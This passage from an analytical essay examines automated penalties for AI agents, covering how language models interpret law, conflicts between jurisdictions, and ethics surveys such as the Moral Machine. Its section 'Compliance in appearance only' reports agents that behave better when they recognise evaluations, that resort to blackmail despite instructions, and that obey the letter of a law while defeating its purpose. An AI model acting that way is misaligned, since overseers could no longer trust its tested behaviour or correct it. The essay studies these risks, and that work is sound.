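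If the prediction is right, Kaplow's trade-off in costs largely disappears, but the argument from open texture still applies because somebody has to state the goal in a form the software can measure. For the driver, somebody has to decide how many minutes of delay are worth one avoided injury. For the trading agent, a goal such as "fair and orderly markets" is at least as open to interpretation as "no manipulation". Microdirectives move the unsettled choice from the wording of the law to the software's objective, where fewer people are likely to notice it.

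### Letting a language model read the law

The main reply to the argument is that nobody has to convert the law into fixed conditions. O'Keefe and colleagues point out that older work on machine compliance assumed computers could not understand open-ended legal language, so experts would have to hard-code a few specific constraints. Language models have overturned that assumption. An AI agent can look up the relevant statutes and cases, reason about how they apply, follow changes in the law and consult a lawyer when it is stuck. O'Keefe and colleagues want law-following AI to work this way, and contrast it with an "AI henchman", which breaks the law for its user whenever that seems worthwhile.

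The strongest version of the reply is that people have always obeyed laws that nobody could formalise. A competent broker can't define manipulation, but still avoids it nearly all the time. An agent that reads the law as well as the broker should be able to do the same. O'Keefe and colleagues ask for no more than this. They would let agents take some legal risks, and they prioritise fundamental laws, such as the core of criminal law, and high-stakes settings, especially government. They would impose legal duties directly on agents without making the agents legal persons.

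*Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (Kolt, Caputo and colleagues, 2026) places this proposal in the wider field of legal alignment, which means designing AI systems to follow legal rules, principles and methods. This includes making systems comply with the law, using lawyers' methods of interpretation to guide them in new situations, and using legal structures, such as the duties of human agents, as models for trustworthy AI. Much of its appeal is its legitimacy, since in a democracy the public has more say over the law than over a company's instructions to its models. Kolt and colleagues describe legal compliance as a minimum standard of good behaviour, to be combined with other safeguards.

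*Evidence of conceptual mastery in the application of rules* (2025) reports experiments in which models judged whether people in short stories had broken a rule. The models' answers depended on both the rule's text and its purpose, as human answers do. Changing the instructions and the rating scale shifted the answers but did not remove this pattern. A model that considers purpose may therefore be able to identify a fine for a war memorial as odd.

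The reply works better for an agent deciding what to do than for a program deciding whether to punish. Suppose a trading agent can't tell whether a series of orders would be manipulative. It can place different orders, trade more slowly or ask a lawyer. Once the orders are in the market, a penalty program can only take the deposit or leave it. Punishing also requires authority. Anyone may interpret the law to guide their own conduct, but even a good interpretation doesn't by itself entitle them to take someone else's money.

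### Choosing a method of interpretation

Even a skilled reader of law needs a method for interpreting unclear rules. Textualists give most weight to the ordinary meaning of the words, and purposivists to what the law was meant to achieve. If a rule bans vehicles from a park, a textualist agent would probably keep out a truck intended as a war memorial, and a purposivist agent would probably let it in. Kolt and colleagues list the choice of method as an open design decision, along with which country's law applies and how strong a guarantee of compliance to require.

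He and colleagues show what can happen when nobody makes the decision. They told GPT-4 that it was operating a lift and had to obey Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, which forbid a robot to harm people or let them come to harm. In the scenario, the city was under lockdown because of a deadly virus, and a couple asked to go down to the lobby. GPT-4 locked them in the lift for their own safety. It later released them, reasoning that keeping them there had begun to do more harm than good.

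To measure the problem, He and colleagues took 56 principles that Anthropic published to guide its Claude models and rephrased them as rules. Five open models judged whether the AI's replies in real conversations complied with each rule. For 20 of the 56 rules, at least one model disagreed with the others in more than half of the conversations. That share was above 85% for two rules, one about equality and one requiring a response to "indicate a desire solely for humanity's benefit".

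He and colleagues then tried two remedies based on how legal systems deal with unclear statutes. Both aimed to reduce entropy, a measure of disagreement:

*D* = −Σ *p*(*y*) log₂ *p*(*y*),

where *p*(*y*) is the share of judges who give verdict *y*. With yes-or-no verdicts, *D* is 0 when all the judges agree and 1 when they split evenly. A four-to-one split gives about 0.72.

The first remedy is to give models a shared strategy for interpreting rules, similar to the canons of interpretation that guide human judges. The researchers told all five models to use the same strategy, chosen from 12 that included narrow and broad reading, and tested them on 5,000 conversations and the five most disputed rules. For every rule, the models disagreed most, or close to it, when they were given no strategy. But the strategies that reduced disagreement on one rule did not always do so on another.

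The other remedy is to reword the rules, much as a regulator clarifies a statute. One model repeatedly rewrote each rule to find wording that would lead a judge model to the same verdict under all 12 strategies. For the five rules tested, average entropy fell from 0.27–0.41 to 0.02–0.10. Most of the seven people who checked the best rewrites saw no substantial change in meaning.

The details of the rewrites are less reassuring. One original rule required responses to "discourage and oppose" torture and slavery. The new version required only that responses "not promote or condone" them, so a response no longer had to speak against them. Most everyday conversations have nothing to do with torture, and judges could reasonably differ on whether a helpful answer about something else "opposes" it. Some of the high initial disagreement was therefore probably about whether a badly drafted rule applied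 at all. Clearer drafting can fix that, but it can't settle what counts as manipulation.

Gur-Arieh and colleagues object to the aim of making models agree on what a rule means. If reasonable people disagree about what benefits humanity, they argue, then disagreement among models accurately reflects that, and rewording the rule until the models agree hides a moral choice. Agreement could be worse than disagreement if it gave the impression that only one reading was possible. In part, He and colleagues accept this, since they acknowledge that ambiguity can be valuable and that consistent verdicts may still miss what the rule's author intended.

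Disagreement can also help identify hard cases. Gur-Arieh and colleagues describe a content-moderation system that tests each case against several paraphrases of the same policy and sends it to human policymakers if the verdicts differ. A penalty scheme could do the same, whereas a purely coded condition gives no sign that a case is hard. The share of cases people would have to decide depends on the rule. For rules like the 20 most disputed in He and colleagues' experiment, it might be more than half.

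Without instructions, the models leaned towards broad readings, although this varied from rule to rule. Under a traditional legal canon, judges do the opposite with penal laws and resolve real doubt in favour of the accused. Anyone who uses a language model to trigger fines should therefore tell it how to treat doubtful cases.

### How stable the readings are

A penalty should not depend on how someone phrases a question to a model. In *Prompting from the bench*, Purushothama, Min and colleagues (2025) used 138 hypothetical insurance disputes to test whether phrasing changes models' answers. In one dispute, a policy covers a car's "accessories" and an accident damages a satellite navigation system inside the car. The researchers asked 15 models whether the policy covered each loss, phrasing the question in nine ways. Some versions swapped "yes or no" for "no or yes", and others asked whether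 the model disagreed that the person was covered.

Models reached the same conclusion under all nine phrasings in only nine of the 2,070 combinations of model and dispute. Three models each gave a single answer to all 138 disputes when asked the plain yes-or-no question, so they can hardly have been responding to the facts. GPT-4 was the most consistent, giving the same verdict under at least seven phrasings in 125 disputes. Its answers were also closest to those of the more than 1,300 people who had considered the same disputes. Even with a cut-off chosen to suit the human data, however, it matched the majority view only 83% of the time, compared with 61% for always answering "covered".

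The test was severe because some phrasings piled up negatives that confuse people too, and the researchers scored the first word of each answer, which gave the models no room to reason. Most of the models were small, and all are now old. *Speaking of Language* (2026) reports that the best commercial models are less sensitive to phrasing than smaller ones, although they still sometimes give implausible answers when they have to choose yes or no. The legal scholar Jonathan Choi is more pessimistic. He rewrote each of five interpretive questions 2,000 times and found that model judgements are "highly sensitive to prompt phrasing, output processing methods, and choice of model" (quoted in *Generative Gap Filling*, 2026).

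Newer models have a different weakness, which matters more for law because there are so many laws. In *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters*, Liao, Nadeem and colleagues (2026) gave six models, including Claude Haiku 5.5 and GPT-5.6 Luna, 500 conversations and 57 rules simplified from OpenAI's published guidelines for its own models. Each model judged every conversation against the whole rulebook at once and against each rule separately. The two methods should agree, since breaking any rule means breaking the rulebook.

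With two rules, the verdicts conflicted in roughly 10–30% of conversations, and with all 57, in 40–80%. In one conversation, an AI had told a parent that melatonin was generally safe for a 10-year-old. Claude Haiku 5.5 found a breach when it saw only the rule against giving regulated advice, but not when it saw that rule along with the other 56.

Part of the increase may be simple arithmetic. Suppose a model wrongly reports a breach 2% of the time when it considers one rule. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false report across 57 separate questions is

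1 − 0.98⁵⁷ ≈ 68%.

The single reading of the whole rulebook might then be better. But arithmetic can't explain the whole difference, because Liao and colleagues also found differences when they compared verdicts rule by rule. Depending on the model, 65% to 79% of the rules showed a statistically significant difference, and the model was almost always more lenient when it saw the full rulebook. Many of the largest shifts were on rules about style, such as being warm, but all six models also became more lenient about a safety rule against pursuing goals beyond those the AI had been given.

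Liao and colleagues tried several remedies. Making the models go through the rules one at a time helped three of them and made two worse. Further training cut one model's conflict rate from 70.9% to 37.5%. Rewriting the rulebook to specify which rules take priority removed the conflict in about a fifth of conversations but created a new one in 4%. A legal code contains thousands of provisions, so an operator who lets a model impose penalties has to decide whether to show it one provision or many, and that choice can determine who is penalized.

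### What models consider reasonable

Lawmakers most often delegate a question by setting a standard of reasonableness, and models' judgments of what is reasonable can be compared directly with people's. In *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots*, Patel, Wenger and Buccafusco (2026) asked 500 people and 26 models for numbers, such as how many hours' notice a landlord should give before entering a home. About half the people gave the figure they considered reasonable, and the rest gave the figure they considered ideal. Each model answered all 25 questions 20 times.

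The models' answers mostly fell within the range of human answers, but the spread differed significantly on 20 of the 25 questions, usually because the models' answers varied less. For example, nearly all the models said that reasonable notice from a landlord was 24 hours. Patel and colleagues observe that models sometimes treat a standard as a fixed rule. If such a model enforced the notice requirement, a landlord who had a good reason for giving only 20 hours' notice might face the same penalty as one who gave none.

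Some answers also leaned towards governments and companies. The median person thought the government could reasonably detain an immigrant for 10 days before deportation, whereas the median model answer was 90 days. People thought carmakers should spend 15% of profits on extra safety features, and the models' answer was 5%. The models' detention answer may instead reflect American law, which sets a 90-day period for removing someone after a final order, while people were giving an opinion. Across all the questions, the models' answers were slightly closer to those of people who were white, male, older or more educated.

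The questions were short and the models had to answer with a bare number, so the study shows their starting assumptions better than it shows how they would judge a full set of facts. *The Generative Reasonable Person* (2025) concludes from three studies of its own that models can be a useful proxy for lay opinion. But it notes that negligence law concerns what a reasonable person should do as well as what one would do. Even a model that predicted public opinion perfectly would not settle what a reasonable person should do.

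Gaps raise a similar difficulty. *Generative Gap Filling* hid terms from contracts and asked people and models to supply them. Experienced lawyers predicted 59% of the missing terms, and the models also did well. About two-thirds of the models' success came from general expectations about how such deals work, and a third from the particular contract. Filling gaps with the usual terms makes sense in an established trade, but markets where AI agents deal with one another are new and have few settled customs for a model to draw on.

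### Compliance in appearance only

All these tests assume that the model is trying to read the law correctly. Hernandez Delgado (2025), in *The Law-Following AI Framework*, accepts that legal systems could impose duties on AI agents, but doubts that developers can make agents reliably obey. Capable models can recognise evaluations and behave better during them. In Anthropic's experiments, agents sometimes resorted to blackmail or other harmful acts despite explicit instructions not to. Hernandez Delgado warns of "performative compliance", in which an agent appears to obey the law during testing but breaks it when oversight weakens.

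She also sees a dilemma in training agents to follow the law. An agent trained to follow the letter of the law may look for ways to comply with the wording while defeating its purpose. Training it to follow the spirit instead requires it to work out what the law is for, which takes moral and social judgement. Law-following was supposed to be easier to specify than human values, but following the spirit of the law depends on those values.

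The dilemma is real but probably overstated. Working out why spoofing is banned takes some judgement about markets, but far less than deciding what is good for people in general. Court decisions and regulators' guidance narrow the question further. It is still difficult to make an agent care about the answer, and O'Keefe and colleagues concede that current methods can't guarantee that it will. Hernandez Delgado proposes tests to catch agents that obey only when watched, training that makes lawful conduct part of how a model describes itself, and continued monitoring after release.

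Automated penalties don't depend on the agent's goodwill, but they deter only the breaches that their coded conditions can detect. An agent looking for ways to follow the letter of a law while defeating its purpose will find the most opportunities where the law is unclear, which is also where the program is least likely to catch it.

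## Which region's law applies

An AI agent that deals with people in several countries can fall under several laws at once, even when the meaning of each is clear. Conflict of laws is the body of law that decides which country's or state's law governs a case with links to several. It relies on connecting factors, which are facts that tie a case to one legal system, such as the place of harm or a party's home. Chaffer wants penalties for AI agents to reflect regional law, so somebody has to choose the region before a program can take a deposit as a penalty.

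### How courts choose the law

Which court may hear a case and which law it applies are separate questions, so a German court can decide a dispute under Californian law. *Challenges for Generative AI in Legal Reasoning* (2025) explains that in the European Union, the Brussels I Recast regulation determines which court may hear a case, while Rome I determines which law governs a contract. Another regulation, Rome II, determines which law applies to most harm outside contracts.

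Once a court has the case, it works through roughly four steps:

| Step | What code can do | What needs judgment |
|---|---|---|
| Classify the issue | Match a claim to a list of categories | Decide which category fits when the facts suit two |
| Find the connecting factors | Look up server locations, company addresses and declared homes | Decide where an agent "operates" or where a loss falls |
| Choose the law | Apply a fixed rule, such as "the place of damage" | Apply exceptions, or weigh one state's interests against another's |
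| Check local limits | Keep a list of mandatory local rules | Decide whether a foreign rule offends basic public policy |

A court uses its own country's conflict rules to decide which law applies, so courts in two countries can choose different laws for the same facts. A smart contract belongs to no country and has no conflict rules until its designers supply some. The designers could divide the work among several AI agents, with one finding the right court and another the applicable law. *Challenges for Generative AI in Legal Reasoning* notes that this still relies on the agents interpreting ambiguous rules correctly.

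### A German seller and an agent on Irish servers

Suppose a Singapore firm deploys an AI agent on servers in Ireland. A user in California who sells used camera lenses tells the agent to increase sales. The agent posts false reviews on an online marketplace claiming that a rival in Munich sells repaired lenses as new, and the rival loses €20,000 in orders. The Singapore firm has locked a deposit in a smart contract that slashes the deposit if the agent breaks "applicable law".

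If the seller sues in Germany, the court first has to classify the claim. False reviews by a competitor could count as unfair competition, which Rome II covers, or as defamation, which it excludes. For defamation, the court would apply Germany's own conflict-of-laws rules, which default to the law of the place where the responsible person acted but let the victim choose the law of the place where the harm occurred. That default is hard to apply here because it is unclear where anyone acted.

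Kolt and colleagues list connecting factors that could tie an AI system's conduct to a legal system. In this case they point to four places:

- The servers are in Ireland.
- The deployer is in Singapore, and so is the developer if the firm built the agent itself.
- The user is in California.
- The person harmed is in Germany.
- The agent could be said to operate in Ireland, where its code runs, or in Germany, where buyers read the reviews.

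Software could collect most of these facts from geolocation data, account records and contracts, as Kolt and colleagues suggest. But the facts don't determine which connecting factor should decide which region's law applies.

Under Rome II, harm aimed at a single competitor usually falls under the law of the country where the damage occurs, which here is Germany. A program could apply that rule if an oracle reported the place of damage, although this would be harder if the seller had lost customers in several countries. The regulation also has an exception for cases that are manifestly more closely connected with another country. A Californian court would instead compare how much each state's policies would suffer if that state's law did not apply, which is much harder to code. Singapore's courts have traditionally asked, with some exceptions, whether the act was wrongful both in Singapore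 and in the place where it happened.

The place of damage is a poor basis for choosing the applicable law for some digital harm. *Party Autonomy in Determining the Law Applicable to Non-contractual Obligations* (2026) argues that this test cannot work effectively for cross-border data transfers, and considers using the law that governs the parties' contract instead. Rome II already allows businesses to agree in advance on the law for claims outside their contract. Such an agreement could help in a dispute between the Singapore firm and its Californian user, but not in a dispute with the German seller, who has no contract with either.

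Even if the court had chosen Californian law, it would still apply German rules that protect vital public interests, and it could refuse a Californian rule that was manifestly incompatible with German public policy. Excessive punitive damages are a standard example. A smart contract that took €200,000 for a €20,000 loss might meet a similar objection, though taking the money would be easier to defend if it were a deposit the firm had agreed to risk.

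A German court that treated the reviews as unfair competition would therefore probably apply German law. A program that chose the law by server location would apply Irish law, and one that chose it by the deployer's address would apply Singapore's.

### Three kinds of clash

The agent has to act before any court chooses, so a cautious designer might tell it to obey the strictest law that could apply. If *P*₁ is the set of actions that the first country permits, *P*₂ the set that the second permits, and so on, the agent may choose only from

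*P*₁ ∩ *P*₂ ∩ … ∩ *P*ₙ,

the actions that every country permits. Whether this works depends on how the laws clash.

Applying the strictest law everywhere works when laws set different thresholds. If one country lets people use an investing agent from the age of 16 and another from 18, an age limit of 18 satisfies both. But 16- and 17-year-olds in the first country then can't use an agent that their own legislature allows them to use. Adding more countries can only raise the limit, so the strictest legislature effectively sets it for people in other countries, who have no vote in that legislature's elections.

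The strategy fails when one law requires what another forbids, because no action complies with both. In a 1987 case involving the French aircraft maker Aérospatiale, the US Supreme Court held that American courts could order a company to produce evidence even though a French statute made handing it over a crime. A company in that position breaks French law if it complies and defies an American court if it refuses or does nothing, and neither law is stricter than the other.

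A clash can also go unnoticed when two legal systems use the same words differently. German law extends the duty of good faith to negotiations, while the duty that American courts read into contracts generally covers only how the parties perform them. An agent that pretends to negotiate with a supplier to learn its prices could breach the German duty without breaching the American one. If a database lists "act in good faith" for both countries, a program that compares the entries will find no clash. It will then apply the same coded interpretation to both, and the "strictest rule" setting will have no effect.

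### Locating users in the Yahoo case

Courts and companies have been arguing about geolocation since at least 2000, when two French groups, the League Against Racism and Antisemitism and the Union of Jewish Students, sued Yahoo in Paris. Yahoo's American auction site let people in France view Nazi objects, and displaying such objects was an offence there. Yahoo replied that its services were aimed mainly at Americans and its servers were in the United States. In the County Court of Paris' *Interim Court Order* (2000), the judge still found a connecting link with France, because the display broke French law and caused harm in France, and because Yahoo was already showing French-language advertisements to visitors from France.

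Three experts advised the court on whether Yahoo could identify those visitors from their IP addresses, the numbers that identify devices on the internet. An association of French internet providers reported that about 79% of connections had addresses that were identifiably French, and a survey found that 87% of home users were customers of its members. Multiplying these shares gives

0.87 × 0.79 ≈ 0.69,

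which is close to the experts' estimate of 70%. Customers of AOL in France, for example, appeared to be in Virginia. Two of the experts proposed asking visitors with ambiguous addresses to declare their nationality, which they thought would bring the success rate close to 90%. The third, Vinton Cerf, who had helped design the internet's basic protocols, objected that people could lie and that many would consider the question an invasion of privacy.

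The judge gave Yahoo three months to comply, after which it would owe 100,000 francs for each day of delay. He also pointed out that Yahoo could stop deliveries to French addresses even when it could not tell where a visitor was.

The experts' percentages measure how many French visitors a filter would catch. Anyone designing a penalty program would also need to know how often it would wrongly place someone in France. The experts gave no figure for that, although they noted that a foreigner could dial a French provider and receive a French address. Geolocation has improved since 2000, as have tools for hiding a location, but even perfect geolocation would supply only one connecting factor.

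Yahoo then asked an American court to protect it from the French order. In November 2001 Judge Jeremy Fogel ruled that the order violated the company's right to free speech and blocked its enforcement in the United States (Wolverton, 2001, *Court shields Yahoo from French laws*). An appeals court reversed that decision in August 2004 for lack of jurisdiction over the French groups, according to a list of the rulings kept by EFF, a digital rights organisation. A larger panel reheard the appeal and ordered the case dismissed in 2006, though no majority agreed on the reason. American courts therefore never finally decided whether the French groups could collect the fine.

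Normally, someone who wins a lawsuit in one country and wants to collect in another has to ask a court there to enforce the judgment, and that court can refuse on grounds of public policy. Automatic slashing skips this step. If Yahoo had locked a deposit in a smart contract programmed to enforce the French order, the contract would have started paying out the daily penalty of 100,000 francs before any American judge could consider it.

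The case also shows a drawback of following the strictest law. The French judge suggested that it would cost Yahoo "very little" to ban Nazi symbols from its auctions altogether. Yahoo did so in January 2001, though it said its reasons were independent of the French order, and Americans lost access to sales that were legal in their own country. Many people would not regret that loss, but a program that always applied the strictest law would also remove political criticism or religious material everywhere if one country banned it.

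### Traffic law and driverless cars

Traffic law should be a relatively easy test for coded regional law, because a car is in one place at a time and that place's law governs how it drives. In *A Path Towards Legal Autonomy*, Constant, Westermann and colleagues (2024) imagine a manufacturer that sells self-driving cars in France, Australia and the United States. The manufacturer could code each country's rules into the cars before shipping them, but Constant and colleagues think this would take too much work to scale. They propose that a language model extract the rules from legal texts and turn them into a series of questions, and that a Bayesian network (a diagram of linked probabilities) calculate whether the car meets the requirements.

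The example applies the method to one article of the California Vehicle Code, which the car's software uses to decide whether it may start its engine. The same method could in principle process French or Australian law. But the example is a proof of principle about permission to operate and does not show that a car could cross a border and correctly apply the new country's rules on priority, overtaking or reasonable speed.

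Regions also differ over who receives the ticket and what it leads to. Since 1 July 2026, California police have been able to issue a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance" to the manufacturer when a driverless car appears to break a traffic law. Under the California Department of Motor Vehicles memo *Notice of Autonomous Vehicle Noncompliance Reporting Requirements* (2026), an officer can leave the notice in the car with the registration papers. The manufacturer must forward it to the department within 72 hours, or within 24 if the officer thought the car was dangerous.

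The notice opens an investigation instead of demanding a payment. The Washington Times (2026) reported that the department decides what the company has to fix and can restrict, suspend or revoke its permit if the company can't fix it. In November 2026 the state used its power over permits against Waymo, which runs driverless taxis. It ordered Waymo off California's freeways after the company's cars encountered construction zones on Highway 101, according to KTVU's *Waymo ordered to stop driving on California freeways due to 'imminent hazard'* (2026).

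Under a 2017 Texas law, the owner of an automated driving system counts as the vehicle's operator for traffic offences, so police can treat the company much like a human driver. Parking tickets are even simpler because they are usually issued to the vehicle rather than a driver. Herger (2026) reports in *Waymo Slapped With About 8,300 Traffic tickets in 18 Months* that Waymo received 8,309 parking tickets in San Francisco between January 2025 and mid-July 2026 and paid $957,008, about $115 each. In Austin, Popa (2026) counts $9,325 in parking fines in *Waymo keeps parking in tow-away zones in Austin*, including fines for 64 violations in tow-away zones.

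A penalty program for driverless cars would need to encode each city's consequences for a violation as well as its rules. Running a red light might lead to a citation in Austin and an investigation in San Francisco, though San Francisco would give the same car an ordinary fine for parking badly. A program that imposed the same fine for running a red light in both cities would be wrong in at least one of them, even if their bans were identical.

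California also has a rule that is well suited to software because it uses exact coordinates and a numerical deadline. According to California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), local emergency officials can send manufacturers an electronic boundary around an incident, and the companies must direct their cars to leave the area within two minutes. But the penalty is not automatic, since a breach may lead to permit restrictions or suspension "depending on the circumstances of the incident".

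### Legal context clauses

Blycha and colleagues propose choosing the applicable law separately for each act by an online agent. A legal context clause in their architecture lists the jurisdictions and kinds of activity in which an agent works and links each to the relevant statutes, regulations and court decisions. When the agent is about to act, the other party's jurisdiction, the type of data and the type of activity determine which provisions apply. The interlock then checks the act against those provisions and the contract's terms.

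Because a legislature can change the law retrospectively, a full record of which version of a provision applied needs both the date of the act and the version in force when the system evaluated it. The law also has to be available to software. Australia's official register offers a free interface that returns federal legislation as it stood on a given date. Singapore publishes its statutes online but provides no such interface, and the authoritative text is the one in the government's gazette.

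Legal context clauses organise the law well once someone has chosen it, but the parties make that choice when they draft the clause. A clause based on the other party's jurisdiction has already adopted a connecting factor, and it may be the wrong one. In the false reviews case, the agent deals with the marketplace, not the Munich seller. If the marketplace is an American company, the clause could select American law and leave out the German law that protects the seller, unless the drafter also made it cover people affected by the agent's acts.

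### Whether language models keep jurisdictions apart

Language models could make these choices case by case, but they tend to assume a country when nobody specifies one. In *Which Institutional Frameworks Do Chatbots Assume?*, Wang and Suresh (2026) gave seven models 60 short topics, such as unemployment insurance, in English and in Chinese. When free to answer as they liked, the models often compared several countries or spoke in general terms. When told to give one answer, they assumed American law in 74.5% of replies to English prompts and Chinese law in 53.3% of replies to Chinese prompts.

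A penalty program that requires a verdict puts a model under similar pressure. If the Munich seller complained in English, a model might apply American law because of the language. But the prompts were deliberately vague, and a real complaint would probably mention Germany.

Naming the jurisdiction helps but does not remove the problem. In *Right Number, Wrong State?*, Feng (2026) asked two models for income limits under Medicaid, the American public health insurance programme for people with low incomes. Each of the 153 questions named a state or the District of Columbia and defined the requested figure exactly. On 25 questions, GPT-5.6 Sol gave the same wrong answer in two separate runs, and that answer matched another state's current limit. Claude Sonnet 5.5 did so on 10. When asked about infants in New Mexico, for instance, GPT-5.6 Sol gave New York's limit of 405%.

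Some of these matches may be coincidences. Feng excluded answers that matched the named state's own limit from an earlier year. Without this and similar checks, the counts would have been 47 and 37. The models answered from memory, with little or no room to reason, so the results do not apply to a system that looks up the law.

*CrossLex* (Yang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) asks models what legal conclusion follows from the same events in China, California and Germany. A 16-year-old who buys an online membership, for example, may be able to cancel the contract in California, while in Germany the contract needs a parent's or guardian's approval. GPT-5.6 correctly answered 99.6% of questions about one named jurisdiction. When it had to match each jurisdiction to a conclusion from a shared list, it got all three right only 43.7% of the time, compared with 86.9% for Claude Opus 4.8.

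Part of GPT-5.6's drop may be due to the format. If it were only swapping two jurisdictions, it would still get the third right, so its scores for individual jurisdictions should be well above 43.7%. They were only 47–51%, which suggests it usually got either everything right or almost everything wrong. The near-perfect scores on single jurisdictions also call for some caution, because Yang and colleagues kept only questions on which three other models had agreed. Giving models retrieved legal texts improved some answers, but gains were limited on a score that also required the right citations.

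These experiments test whether a model can keep different laws apart. None of them requires a model to classify a dispute, weigh the connecting factors and choose which law applies, as an agent or penalty program would have to do in the four-country case. Kolt and colleagues call for evaluations of this ability.

### Who should choose the law

Letting the parties choose makes it clearer which law applies. Businesses already name a governing law in their contracts, and a program can read that choice without tracing anyone's location. A developer could also set a default for every deployment, since it knows where its system is likely to run. But developers and users both have reason to pick a lenient law, and the people their agents harm may never have agreed to it. European law partly addresses this problem in consumer contracts, where a business that targets consumers in a country generally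 cannot use a choice-of-law clause to remove their mandatory protections there.

A protocol, meaning a shared set of technical rules for everyone on a network, could avoid choosing among national laws by supplying its own. *Incentivized Symbiosis* (Chaffer, Goldston and Gemach D.A.T.A. I, 2024) describes a "social contract" between humans and AI, encoded on a blockchain, that defines rules and incentives. Agents from any country would then face the same rules and know them in advance. This could work well for disputes among members because they accept the rules by joining, just as traders accept an exchange's rules and penalties. However, the protocol would not bind the Munich seller, who did not join the network, and a national court would still apply its mandatory rules to members.

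Legislators can bind people who never agreed to their rules, and they can be voted out. But each legislature acts for its own territory, so two can claim authority over the same website, as happened in the Yahoo case. They can reduce such overlaps by agreeing on common rules for which country's law applies, as European countries did with Rome II. Courts can handle exceptions better because they hear the facts and both sides' arguments, but they usually rule long after the act, which is too late for an agent that posts hundreds of reviews an hour.

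Much of this disagreement depends on whether the person who bears the loss accepted the choice of law. If everyone affected is a business that signed the same contract, there is little reason to stop them from choosing a law and having software apply it. For harm to outsiders, legislators have a much better claim to set the connecting factor, with courts deciding the exceptions. A deposit scheme could handle both cases by naming a country whose conflict rules it will follow when its agents harm someone outside the network. That would give the smart contract the starting point it lacks, although the outsider could still sue elsewhere and get a different result.

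## Ethical frameworks and social norms as grounds for a penalty

An AI agent can behave badly while obeying the law, even when everyone agrees which law applies. Suppose a user asks an agent to arrange dinner on Saturday. The agent books tables at five restaurants, lets the user pick one at seven o'clock that evening, and then cancels the other four. If none of the restaurants charges for late cancellations, the agent has probably broken no law, but many people would say it acted wrongly. Chaffer's validators could take that view into account because they would judge a contested loss by ethical frameworks and social norms as well as regional law.

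### Two grounds for the same objection

People who reason carefully disagree about which ethical framework to accept. Someone who thinks in terms of duties might object that a booking is a promise to turn up, and that the agent made four promises it never meant to keep. Someone who judges acts by their consequences would compare the user's convenience with the cost of the empty tables, and might not object if the restaurants could fill them within minutes.

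For social norms, the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri gives an influential and more exact definition in *The Grammar of Society* (2005). On her account, a rule is a social norm in a group if enough members know that it applies to a certain kind of situation and prefer to follow it on two conditions:

- They believe that enough other people follow it (an empirical expectation).
- They believe that enough other people think they should follow it, and may punish them if they don't (a normative expectation).

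A vegetarian who would refuse meat even if everyone else ate it is acting on a moral conviction, because the refusal doesn't depend on what the vegetarian expects others to do or approve of. Drivers who keep to the right are mostly following a convention, because each wants to match the others to avoid a crash, whether or not anyone would disapprove.

Because the preference is conditional, a social norm can weaken quickly without anyone repealing it. A diner who reads that half of all bookings are now cancelled late may stop feeling obliged to turn up, even though their opinion of restaurants hasn't changed.

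A programmer who bases a penalty on ethics or social norms has no legislature or official text to rely on. Social norms are facts about a group, so a good enough survey could establish what they were at the time of the survey, but it could not establish which ethical framework is right.

### What the Moral Machine measured

Designers who can't settle an ethical question might code the majority's opinion instead. *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) collected public opinion about driverless cars on a very large scale. Visitors to its website saw a car that was about to crash and could not save everyone, and clicked on the outcome they preferred. The accidents varied in nine factors: whether the car had to swerve; whether the choice was between passengers and pedestrians, people and pets, or more lives and fewer; whether the pedestrians were crossing legally; and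 the victims' sex, age, fitness and social status.

The site recorded 39.61 million decisions from 233 countries and territories. Visitors most strongly preferred sparing people over pets, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. With the other factors averaged out, they were 49 percentage points more likely to spare a young character than an old one.

Awad and colleagues then grouped the 130 countries with at least 100 respondents by how similar their answers were, which produced three clusters. The Western cluster contains North America and many European countries, and the Eastern cluster includes Japan, Taiwan, Indonesia, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia. The Southern cluster consists of Latin America, France and some countries with French influence. The preference for sparing the young was much weaker in the Eastern cluster and stronger in the Southern cluster, which also had unusually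 strong preferences for sparing women and fit people.

Some of the variation correlated with national conditions. People in countries with greater economic inequality favoured high-status characters more. People in richer countries with stronger legal institutions were harder on pedestrians who crossed illegally.

People differed mostly in how strongly they held a preference, and seldom in its direction. That agreement helps in extreme cases, since few people anywhere would object to a fine for a car that hit a person to save a dog. It doesn't help when preferences conflict, because the answer then depends on which preference is stronger. Two countries may both favour children over older adults and two lives over one, yet disagree about a car that can save either one child or two older adults.

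Even a large majority may be a poor basis for a penalty. Visitors to the Moral Machine website were somewhat more willing to save executives than homeless people, so a program that enforced their views might fine a car for treating the two equally. In 2017 a German ethics commission proposed banning any distinction between victims by personal features such as age, which clashes with the visitors' strong preference for saving children. Awad and colleagues want policymakers to know what the public thinks, partly so that policymakers can prepare for the backlash when a car kills a child, but they do not conclude that the commission was wrong. They also acknowledge that their sample was self-selected and that their scenarios assumed the car knew for certain who would die.

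Public opinion about machines also depends partly on what people believe the law is. Huang (2019), in *Law's Halo and the Moral Machine*, surveyed 952 American adults about a driverless car that swerves to avoid a falling tree and heads towards two cyclists. The car then steers into a ditch, which spares the cyclists but seriously injures the owner. Each respondent read one of three randomly assigned statements about the law before judging the car's decision.

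| Statement about the law | Morally prohibited | Morally permissible | Morally required |
|---|---|---|---|
| The car must put its passengers first | 16.4% | 53.1% | 30.6% |
| The car must minimise casualties | 9.1% | 45.9% | 45.0% |
| The law does not cover this situation | 8.1% | 57.1% | 34.8% |

The share of people who considered the sacrifice morally required was 14 percentage points higher when the law favoured it than when the law opposed it. A designer who surveys the public after a law passes therefore partly measures the law's effect on moral opinion. If a program then adds an "ethical" penalty to the legal one, it may punish the same breach twice.

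But most respondents judged law and morality separately. In the first row of the table, the car broke the law, yet 84% thought its decision permissible or required. Huang tested only one hypothetical scenario, so the effect may differ in size for real accidents.

An operator might prefer to have a language model apply each region's ethics. *Training-Free Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models via Persona Disagreement* (2026) cites a study by Jin and colleagues that extended the Moral Machine to 107 languages and tested 19 models. Most of the models agreed only weakly with the preferences of people in each country.

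Telling a model to answer as a particular kind of person may overcorrect. The same paper cites evidence that such instructions shift a model's moral decisions far more than the corresponding traits shift people's, especially for political views. Almost half a million visitors to the Moral Machine gave their age, education, gender, income, politics and religion, and these traits had little effect on their preferences and did not reverse the direction of any of them.

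### Choosing a definition of unfairness

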